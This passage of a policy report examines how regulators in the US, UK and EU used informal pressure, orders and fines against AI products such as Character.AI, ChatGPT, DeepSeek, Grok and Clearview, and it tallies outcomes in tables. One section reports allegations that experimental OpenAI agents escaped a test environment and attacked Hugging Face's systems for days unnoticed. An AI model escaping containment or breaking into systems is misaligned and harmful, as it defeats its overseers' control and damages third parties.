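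The response of the other six companies that received the FTC's orders suggests that the orders alone were not enough to stop a product. None of the six ended open-ended chatbot conversations for minors that autumn. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September, but it had announced them before the orders, after the parents of another teenager sued it. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, a week after the deadline in the states' second letter, but it was also about to face New Mexico's attorney general in a child safety trial and had promised parental controls for the characters the previous October.

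The lawsuits alone do not explain the timing, though. Character.AI had been defending the Garcia case for a year, and in that time had only added safeguards, such as a separate model for teenagers. By autumn 2025 it faced more lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a real prospect of legislation. The FTC's orders probably helped bring the decision forward, but the lawsuits look like the main cause, so the case is weak evidence that an information order can stop an AI product.

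Character.AI also had less to lose by giving in than a company whose users were mostly children. People had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, according to figures from Kentucky's complaint cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). More than 2.1 million of those accounts, about a tenth, had a declared age under 18. The true share of minors was probably higher, since children can lie about their age.

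The same problem limits what Character.AI's age restriction achieved. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates welcomed the announcement, but that it raised questions about how the company would check ages. A year later, the states complained that the restriction covered only users the company correctly identified as minors and did not apply to a feature called Stories. They also pointed out that the company could drop the restriction at any time.

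Despite the restriction, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January, 44 days after the deadline for cutting minors off, alleging unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices. Other states negotiated with the company over how to address their concerns but could not reach agreement. As of October 2026, no other attorney general had sued the company. The threat implied by a letter with dozens of signatures was therefore real, but much smaller than a reader might expect from the number of signatures.

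### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell its business under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It said it would wind the platform down if no buyer offered to keep it running.

Regulators were at most one of several causes of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and emphasises the cost of development. Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) adds that lawsuits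 by at least seven families hastened the decline. If the platform had closed, counting the closure as a halt obtained by informal pressure would have been misleading.

The bankruptcy gave the states a new opening, because a judge had to approve any sale. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court what they would want from a buyer. Their conditions included:

- age checks that did not rely only on the birthdate a user entered
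- limits on open-ended chat for minors
- the removal of characters that posed as doctors, therapists or lawyers
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale

*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.ai's draft contract for bidders left out all nine of the states' conditions. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale in November.

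On 2 December the company announced Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the platform's buyer, with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

The states got further in seven weeks of bankruptcy proceedings than they had in their earlier talks, at least on children's data. They had a judge who could refuse the sale, and the company badly needed the money. But excluding children's data from the sale depends on the company knowing which users are minors. The states believe it probably recorded many children as adults, in which case those children's chats would go to the buyer with everyone else's.

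The restriction on minors' chats was still in force in October 2026, nearly eleven months after it began. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain high safety standards, but the new owner could reverse the restriction unless the court makes it a condition of the sale.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC has also investigated general-purpose chatbots. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing further commercial versions of its GPT models. In July the press obtained a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them.

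No complaint or settlement from that inquiry has become public. ChatGPT stayed available, and OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4 Turbo, that November. The inquiry may have prompted OpenAI to improve its security or its privacy notices, but neither OpenAI nor the FTC has credited it with a specific change. The FTC had asked only for information, not for the halt that the advocacy group requested.

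The FTC's second investigation concerned more serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, the FTC was already investigating AI companies by then, and it confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also name METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a subject of the investigation.

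On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

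These demands put more pressure on companies than the companion chatbot orders did, because a lawsuit may follow and executives who testify may have to explain decisions that the documents leave unclear. The political setting had also changed, since the White House was making its own requests of AI developers. Ferguson said that unsafe AI systems should not be released, but he also accused AI firms of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Companies therefore could not easily tell how far he wanted to restrict them.

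No product is publicly known to have changed because of the demands. The closest case is OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September, to halt the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI may have known about the investigation, but the decision came 16 days before the subpoenas, and Walker attributes it to poor results in safety tests. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The warning shows only what the company thinks might happen, and companies preparing to sell shares have a legal incentive to list every serious risk.

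Other authorities acted despite the FTC's questions. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A company may therefore learn little from one agency's information request about the risk it faces from other authorities.

### Safety commitments in OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more leverage over OpenAI in 2025, because it needed their cooperation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Attorneys general supervise charities in their states and can sue to protect charitable assets. When OpenAI proposed to restructure to raise money more easily, either attorney general could have sued to block the plan.

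OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the offices of the two attorneys general. In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to chatbots and said the company's safety measures were inadequate. They were still reviewing the restructuring, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to address their concerns.

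OpenAI's restructuring went ahead on 28 October. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that a year-and-a-half investigation and extensive negotiations had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. On safety and security questions, the company's directors had to consider its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee kept the authority to require protective measures, including halting a model's release.

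The agreement changed the company itself. OpenAI did not have to withdraw anything, and the attorneys general let a committee inside the organisation decide when a model was too dangerous to release. This has a clear advantage over a letter about a particular chatbot, because it also covers models developed after the parties agreed to it. Its value depends on whether the committee is willing to use its authority against OpenAI's commercial interests.

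The models involved in the Hugging Face attack were still experimental, so a power to halt releases would not have contained them. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). One of the two named defendants was the OpenAI Foundation, whose control of the business he had helped preserve a year earlier.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, OpenAI still lacked adequate control over its own tests after the concessions of 2025.

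The attorneys general obtained these concessions because OpenAI wanted to restructure and they could hold it up. Regulators rarely have such leverage over a company whose product is already on sale, and it weakens once the company has what it needs. Bonta could no longer use the restructuring as leverage after October 2025, and he had to go to court when he wanted more from OpenAI.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

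The FTC can legally require a company to stop using an AI system if the agency's case is strong enough. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system produced thousands of false matches, according to the FTC, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

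In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that included no fine but banned it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

Rite Aid had already switched the system off by the time of the order. The company said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The public pressure at that time came from Reuters, which published an investigation of the system in July 2020. Formal enforcement was far slower than publicity in this case, and its main effect was to keep the system from coming back.

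Character.AI's restriction lacks that effect. Rite Aid could not resume after a change of management or strategy without risking civil penalties. FTC orders also normally bind a company's successors, and Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled. The order also covered the data and algorithms from past use, while Character.AI's restriction only stopped new conversations.

Formal enforcement compares less well when judged by what each company gave up. Rite Aid gave up a security tool that it no longer used, whereas Character.AI turned away paying and potential customers. Rite Aid's agreement to the ban is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI developer would accept a similar order for a popular product. The ban also did not run its full term in practice, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years after the settlement.

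## What binding orders, court action and fines stopped

Unlike the FTC in the Rite Aid case, European regulators have used binding powers against AI systems that were still in use, sometimes within days of learning about a problem. One order made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks, but the facial recognition company Clearview AI has resisted orders and fines for years.

### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

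In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, the US developer of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italian users' personal data, which amounted to a ban. The Garante was worried that Replika gave sexual replies to children and had no real age check. It did not negotiate with Luka first, and the order took effect at once.

The Garante lifted the order in June 2023, on condition that Luka improved its privacy notice and age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the age checks were still inadequate. The emergency order had stopped the service quickly but had not fully solved the problem that prompted it.

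On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. It objected to the breach, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks.

OpenAI itself blocked Italian users on 31 March; the Garante had not told internet providers to cut the connection. The Garante would have found it hard to collect a fine because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. But OpenAI wanted European customers, and regulators in other countries were considering action of their own.

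On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April, after 28 days, with a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to training and a question about the user's age. Meta, which was under no order, took 91 days to reach a similar point in its UK pause. OpenAI had a stronger reason to hurry because its live product was offline, while Meta was only postponing a training run.

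People could also get around the block. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, studied more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet restrictions more. Programmers are better at this than most people, so the block was probably more effective for everyone else.

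### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante kept investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined the company €15 million for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not being open about it. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and promised to appeal. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a public awareness campaign, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI’s €15M fine and it wasn’t even close*.

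The Court of Rome overturned both penalties. It suspended the decision on 21 March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes, and annulled it entirely on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

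OpenAI had opened a European headquarters in Dublin during the investigation, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) its lead authority. PPC Land describes the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. If other courts follow it, a national regulator that starts a case against a foreign developer may lose the right to finish it once the developer opens its European headquarters in another member state.

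Very few generative AI launches have led to GDPR fines. PPC Land describes this penalty as the only one, but that overlooks the fine on Luka. The annulment could not undo the four-week block or the changes OpenAI made to end it, so the Garante's quick provisional order achieved more than the fine it spent 19 months preparing.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became popular worldwide in January 2025. According to Vita Gazette's *DeepSeek blocked in Italy*, on 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they had trained on material scraped from the web. The companies had 20 days to answer but replied within two, saying that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

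The Garante (2025) found this reply "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January, the day it received it, the Garante ordered the companies to stop using Italian users' data and opened an investigation. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, stresses that the order took effect immediately and was definitive, meaning it had no expiry date.

The clearest effect came before the order, when DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on 29 January, the day after the Garante sent its questions. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the app to support its claim that it did not operate in Italy. The website still worked at first, and people who had already installed the app could keep using it.

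Italians could evidently still use DeepSeek for some time. In June 2025 the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its output could be false. The AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. It would have had little reason to pursue the case if the Garante had completely blocked Italian consumers' access.

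There is little evidence on whether blocks slowed DeepSeek's adoption. Microsoft researchers estimated in January 2026 that few people used DeepSeek anywhere in Europe or North America, while its share was high in China, Russia and parts of Africa. Use was also low in European countries that had not blocked it, so low use in Italy is weak evidence that the block worked. The order also did not apply to copies of the model. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an Italian company can run one on its own computers without sending data to China. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the app's removal from app stores made it harder for new Italian users to start.

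Two other regulators first asked DeepSeek to act voluntarily. South Korea's privacy regulator recommended that it suspend new downloads, and DeepSeek did so from 15 February to 28 April 2025 while it corrected its privacy policy. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China or withdraw its apps from German stores. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the apps as illegal content to Apple and Google, which had much more to lose in Germany than DeepSeek and now had to decide whether to remove them.

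### X's promise to the Irish High Court

On 7 May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In July it changed its privacy settings so that EU users had to opt out if they did not want their posts used (Euronews, 2024). X refused the DPC's requests to stop, and in August the DPC applied to the High Court.

X gave way on 8 August, 93 days after the training use began but only about two weeks after the new setting became widely known. Ms Justice Reynolds, who heard the DPC's urgent application, remarked that the rights and freedoms of people across the EU and EEA were at its core. Her remark is unlikely to have encouraged X to wait for her ruling.

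X gave in on 8 August, within days of being taken to court. The DPC dates the proceedings to that same day, but The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) says they began days earlier. X made its promise permanent on 4 September, 27 days after giving in.

X gave up less than some reports suggested. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) describes an undertaking about posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024. X remained free to train on newer posts, at its own legal risk. Euronews, however, wrote that X had agreed to permanently suspend the collection of EU users' data for AI training.

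The halt has lasted within those limits. X had made its promise to a court as well as to the DPC, and there was no ruling for it to appeal.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a US company, has copied billions of photographs of people from websites and social media. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of a face and receive matching images with links to where they appeared. In May 2022, almost two years after announcing its investigation, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' images and delete those it held. By then Clearview no longer served UK organisations, but customers elsewhere could still search for British faces.

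Clearview appealed, and the case has depended on jurisdiction ever since. The first tribunal ruled in Clearview's favour in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal accepted that the data protection rules could apply to a company outside the UK, but found that Clearview's activities fell outside the rules' subject matter because its clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose work the rules do not govern.

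In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision and confirmed that the ICO had the power to act. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that Clearview won permission on 19 December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal. The case was still at that stage in March 2026, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). By then, nearly four years after the fine, no tribunal had ruled on whether Clearview had broken the law. The ICO cannot collect the money while an appeal is pending.

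EU regulators imposed larger fines on Clearview, but these didn't appear to work any better. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had sent no proof that it had complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, a penalty Pinsent Masons also mentions. The five fines total about €96 million.

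There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of this. It told the Dutch regulator that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that Clearview had ignored the EU decisions. Unlike a fine on the company, a criminal case could restrict the managers' travel in Europe and so give them a personal reason to comply.

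### Snap's My AI

In 2023 the ICO came close to stopping My AI, a popular chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Snap had added it to Snapchat, a messaging app that many teenagers use. On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, saying that Snap seemed not to have properly assessed the privacy risks to users, especially those aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have made Snap stop offering My AI in the UK until it had assessed them properly.

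A preliminary notice does not bind the company. Snap kept My AI running, revised its risk assessment and added safeguards. In May 2024, 228 days after the notice, the ICO closed the case because it was satisfied that Snap now complied. The case moved from formal enforcement to informal pressure and resulted in a modification.

The ICO had at least named a specific defect that Snap could correct while the product stayed available. It is less clear how much the correction protected children, since better paperwork does not by itself change how a chatbot talks to them.

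### Grok's sexualised images

The 2026 investigations of Grok allow a closer comparison, because X changed the product early and regulators have been investigating since. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, or put them in sexualised poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

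Ofcom contacted X urgently on 5 January 2026 and demanded an explanation by 9 January. By 7 January the ICO had also urgently asked X and xAI, Grok's developer, for information. X first limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Politicians attacked the change, saying it turned abuse into a paid feature.

On 14 January, nine days after Ofcom's first contact, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X said the restriction covered "all users, including paid subscribers", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children*.

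Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) says that the change followed concerns among regulators around the world. British ministers had also threatened new laws, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the images were in the news every day. Ofcom had opened its formal investigation two days earlier, so X may also have wanted to improve its position before any ruling. These causes can't be separated, but none of them was a binding decision.

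The change is best counted as a modification. Grok went on making and editing images, and X blocked one kind of request.

The formal investigations have been much slower. None had produced a binding decision on the images by early December 2026.

| Regulator | Law | Opened | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | Open, narrowed on 14 October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | Undecided on 3 December |
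| ICO | UK data protection law | 3 February 2026 | Open on 8 October |
| DPC | GDPR | 17 February 2026 | No decision announced |

Ofcom has done the most in public. It tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children's access to harmful content, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

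That fix is the only change to X's service that Ofcom credits to the formal investigation. Ofcom got it by raising a concern with the company, without issuing an order. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

In February, Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate xAI because the Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot, so its case concerns Grok only as part of X. The ICO (2026) is investigating both X and xAI and asking whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok from the start. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is looking at X's use of Europeans' data in the images.

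X's January restrictions do not seem to have ended the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports an investigation that found explicit AI-made images still on the Grok platform in June. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. The main attraction of such an order is that X and xAI could not loosen the safeguards whenever they like, as they can with their own.

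Vergnolle blames the delay more on weak enforcement than on missing laws. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X published three annual reports under it without assessing Grok in any of them. She argues that if the European Commission cannot secure real consequences over child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal content, it has little hope of doing so over more contested content.

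An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer, but this one may speed up enforcement. Under the older law, the Commission has to judge whether X managed its risks adequately, a broad question that is open to dispute. Proving that a tool produces such images should be easier.

### Why some orders worked

| Case | Tool | From first concern to effect | What stopped | How long it lasted | Appeal |
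|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Emergency order | Immediate once the Garante acted | Service in Italy | Under five months | None public |
| ChatGPT | Emergency order | 11 days | Service in Italy | 28 days | Court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek | Questions, then emergency order | 1 day to app removal, 2 to the order | New downloads from Italian app stores | Unclear | None public |
| X's use of posts | Court application | About two weeks | Training on 12 weeks of posts | Permanent | None, as X agreed |
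| Clearview, UK | Fine and order | Almost two years to the order | Nothing confirmed | | Pending in March 2026 |
| Clearview, EU | Fines and orders | Years | Nothing confirmed | | None public |
| Snap's My AI | Preliminary notice | 228 days from notice to closure | Nothing | | No order to appeal |
| Grok's images | Investigations | 9 days to X's own change | One kind of image editing | Still leaky in June 2026 | No decision to appeal |

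Regulators tend to use binding powers on companies that have already refused to cooperate, as X had in 2024, or that deny the law applies to them, as DeepSeek and Clearview did. Simply comparing the success rates of orders and informal pressure would therefore make orders look less effective than they are.

The most obvious difference between X and Clearview is that X runs its European business from Dublin, where a judge can punish it for contempt, while Clearview has no European office and says it has no European customers. But in the United States, where courts can reach it, Clearview settled an Illinois lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing never to sell access to its database to most private US companies.

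An order can work even when the company has no local assets. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, but it blocked Italian users within a day of the Italian regulator's order. It had customers in Italy and hoped for many more across Europe. A company that wants to do business in a country can lose a lot by defying an order there, even if the regulator could never collect a fine.

When a regulator can't compel a company directly, it can act through the businesses that connect the company to its users. Apple and Google control most app downloads on phones, and internet providers can block a site. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored it within weeks, after X had added restrictions. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers withdraw from a service, but it is not publicly known to have tried this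 against X. Such measures work on apps and websites, but they don't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded or prevent training in a foreign data centre.

Orders are also more likely to work when the company is able to carry them out. X had to set aside posts from a known group of users over 12 weeks. European regulators wanted Clearview to remove their countries' residents from a worldwide collection of faces, and Clearview replied that it could not tell from a photograph where somebody lived. Clearview had an interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. The Garante's conditions for ChatGPT were more like X's, because OpenAI could meet most of them with a notice, a form and an extra question at sign-up.

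Speed also mattered, mainly because it let regulators act before the legal arguments were over. The Garante stopped ChatGPT within 11 days of the breach, and three years later a court decided that the regulator had lacked the power to impose the fine. Clearview made the same kind of argument before any halt took effect, and has kept its database throughout. Unless a quick order keeps a company closed during the dispute, it can carry on until the last appeal.

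## How often informal pressure ends in a halt

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often AI companies halt a deployment when a regulator asks. Many of the letters and phone calls regulators use to apply informal pressure do not become public, unlike most orders and fines. Of 19 public cases of informal pressure in the UK, the EU and the US, seven ended in a halt. Three of those seven could be explained entirely by something else, such as a lawsuit.

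### Existing counts

The closest thing to a dataset is CFG's *Enforcement initiative*, a Brussels think tank's tracker last updated on 15 September 2026. It lists enforcement actions and court cases under the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. According to its *Methodology and glossary*, it covers only very large online platforms and search engines and the "gatekeepers" that the Digital Markets Act regulates, so it misses smaller AI developers. It may also miss cases where a company quietly complied with a regulator's letter, because it starts from enforcement actions.

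Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* records some informal pressure, such as a joint statement on AI-generated images that 61 data protection authorities adopted on 23 February 2026. But it tracks what legislatures, courts and governments do, not how companies respond.

Some regulators take no action that a tracker could record. *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes what EU data protection authorities were doing about DeepSeek four weeks after Italy banned it. Several said they were monitoring the app. For some this meant waiting for news from other regulators, and for others it meant warning the public.

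### How data protection cases usually end

Official statistics cover data protection cases of all kinds, and most of these end informally. In 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded 208 complaints about companies operating in more than one EU country. Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 163 of them (78%) ended in an amicable resolution and six (3%) in a decision. Most of the rest were probably dismissals, since the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 34 cross-border cases that the regulator rejected or dismissed. The DPC fined organisations €530.8 million that year, nearly all of it in one case against TikTok.

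The UK figures are similar. Organisations reported 17,431 data breaches in 2025/26, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues report in *The ICO at a turning point* that the ICO closed 91% of breach reports with informal advice and 7% with no further action, and formally investigated only 2%. The ICO issued eight fines and two enforcement notices under the UK GDPR that year. In 2024/25 it issued 36,196 decisions offering advice on complaints, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*, but only two fines and no enforcement notices.

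These figures show that cases normally end informally, but not that companies give up much to settle them. In 2025, 42% of the GDPR complaints that reached the DPC were about access requests, in which people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. Sending the data is often enough to settle such a complaint. DPC staff also visited 13 organisations that had ignored a complaint or request, including restaurants and a doctor's surgery, and some cooperated once they understood their duties. An AI developer with a large legal department already knows its duties, and stopping a training run would cost it far more than answering a letter.

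The ICO's low number of fines has two possible explanations. Bishop and colleagues describe a regulator that would rather prevent harm than be judged by how many fines it issues. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, sees a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation and points out that Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines in a year when the ICO issued two. If Erdos is right, organisations may settle with the ICO so readily because it asks little of them.

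### Nineteen public cases

The cases below meet four conditions:

- A data protection, consumer protection or online safety regulator in the UK, the EU or the US first approached the company between January 2023 and 5 December 2026.
- The approach concerned how an AI product worked, what data it used or whether it should be available.
- The regulator tried an informal tool before any binding one.
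- The company's name and its response are public.

These conditions exclude the competition reviews and OpenAI's restructuring, which concerned ownership, control or market access. They also exclude the Replika and ChatGPT cases in Italy, where the Garante began with an order, and the unnamed companies that promised the DPC not to train on private messages. They exclude DeepSeek's promise to Italy's AGCM to give users clearer warnings because Italian law can make such promises binding.

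Companies share a row if they received the same approach and reacted in the same way. Meta's 2024 training pause has one row, counted under the EU, because Meta made a single decision for the EU and the UK. "No visible change" means no public evidence links a change in the product to the regulator's approach.

The last column shows how well other causes could explain the company's response. The rating is weak if no other public event explains the timing, moderate if another cause contributed but does not explain the whole response, and strong if another cause could explain the whole response.

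| Regulator | Tool | Target | Outcome | Days to outcome | Length of pause | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPC, ICO | Meeting, request | Meta's training on user posts | Halt | 1 | 304 days (UK: 91) | Moderate |
| DPC | Public statement | Bard's EU launch | Halt | Within days | 30 days | Moderate |
| DPC | Request | X's training on Grok Bot data | Halt | Not public | No end announced | Weak |
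| ICO | Enquiries | LinkedIn's training on UK data | Halt | 94 | 368 days | Moderate |
| ICO | Enquiries | Microsoft's Recall | Halt | About 3 weeks | About 10 months | Strong |
| FTC, states | Information orders, letters | Character.AI's chat for minors | Halt | 48 from the FTC's orders | In force in October 2026 | Strong |
| FTC, states | Information orders, letters | Meta's AI characters for teenagers | Halt | Over 4 months from the FTC's orders | Not known | Strong |
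| ICO | Preliminary notice | Snap's My AI | Modification | 228 | | Weak |
| DPC | Supervision | LinkedIn's training on EU data | Modification | Several months | | Weak |
| CMA, ICO | Talks | Muse's UK launch | Modification | Several weeks | | Weak |
| Ofcom, ICO | Urgent questions | Grok's sexualised images | Modification | 9 | | Strong |
| ICO | Talks | OpenAI's Dots | No visible change, but OpenAI agreed to report | | | |
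| ICO | Enquiries | Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | No visible change | | | |
| Berlin commissioner | Request | DeepSeek's apps | No visible change | | | |
| FTC, states | Information orders, letters | Companion chatbots from Alphabet, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | No visible change | | | |
| FTC | Subpoena | ChatGPT, 2023 | No visible change | | | |
| FTC | Subpoenas | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | No visible change | | | |
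| DPC | Requests | X's training on public posts | Moved to formal enforcement | About 2 weeks | | |
| Garante | Questions | DeepSeek in Italy | Moved to formal enforcement | 2 | | |

The totals are:

| | Cases | Halt | Modification | No visible change | Moved to formal enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| EU | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| US | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **19** | **7** | **4** | **6** | **2** |
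| Data protection regulators | 12 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Consumer protection regulators | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Different kinds of regulator together | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 19 cases (37%) ended in a halt, but that share depends heavily on how cases are counted. Counting each company separately would give 25 cases and reduce the share to 28%. Also adding the ten developers in the ICO's foundation model programme, none of which is known to have stopped anything, would reduce it to 20%.

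Data protection regulators obtained all four of the halts that had no strong rival cause. In three of them the company stopped using one source of training data, and in the fourth Google delayed Bard's EU launch. None of the four removed a product that people in the territory were already using. Character.AI and Meta did restrict live products for minors, but both were also facing court cases.

These percentages don't measure how likely a company is to obey a request to stop, because regulators are publicly known to have made one in only four of the 19 cases. Meta agreed in 2024 and X agreed in 2026, but X had refused in 2024 and DeepSeek refused in Germany. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 85%.

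A company's response also depends on which regulator is asking and when. DeepSeek refused in Germany but complied in South Korea, and X changed its response after the DPC took it to court. A single success rate for all companies and regulators would hide these differences, even if there were enough cases to calculate one.

### Why the true rate is unknown

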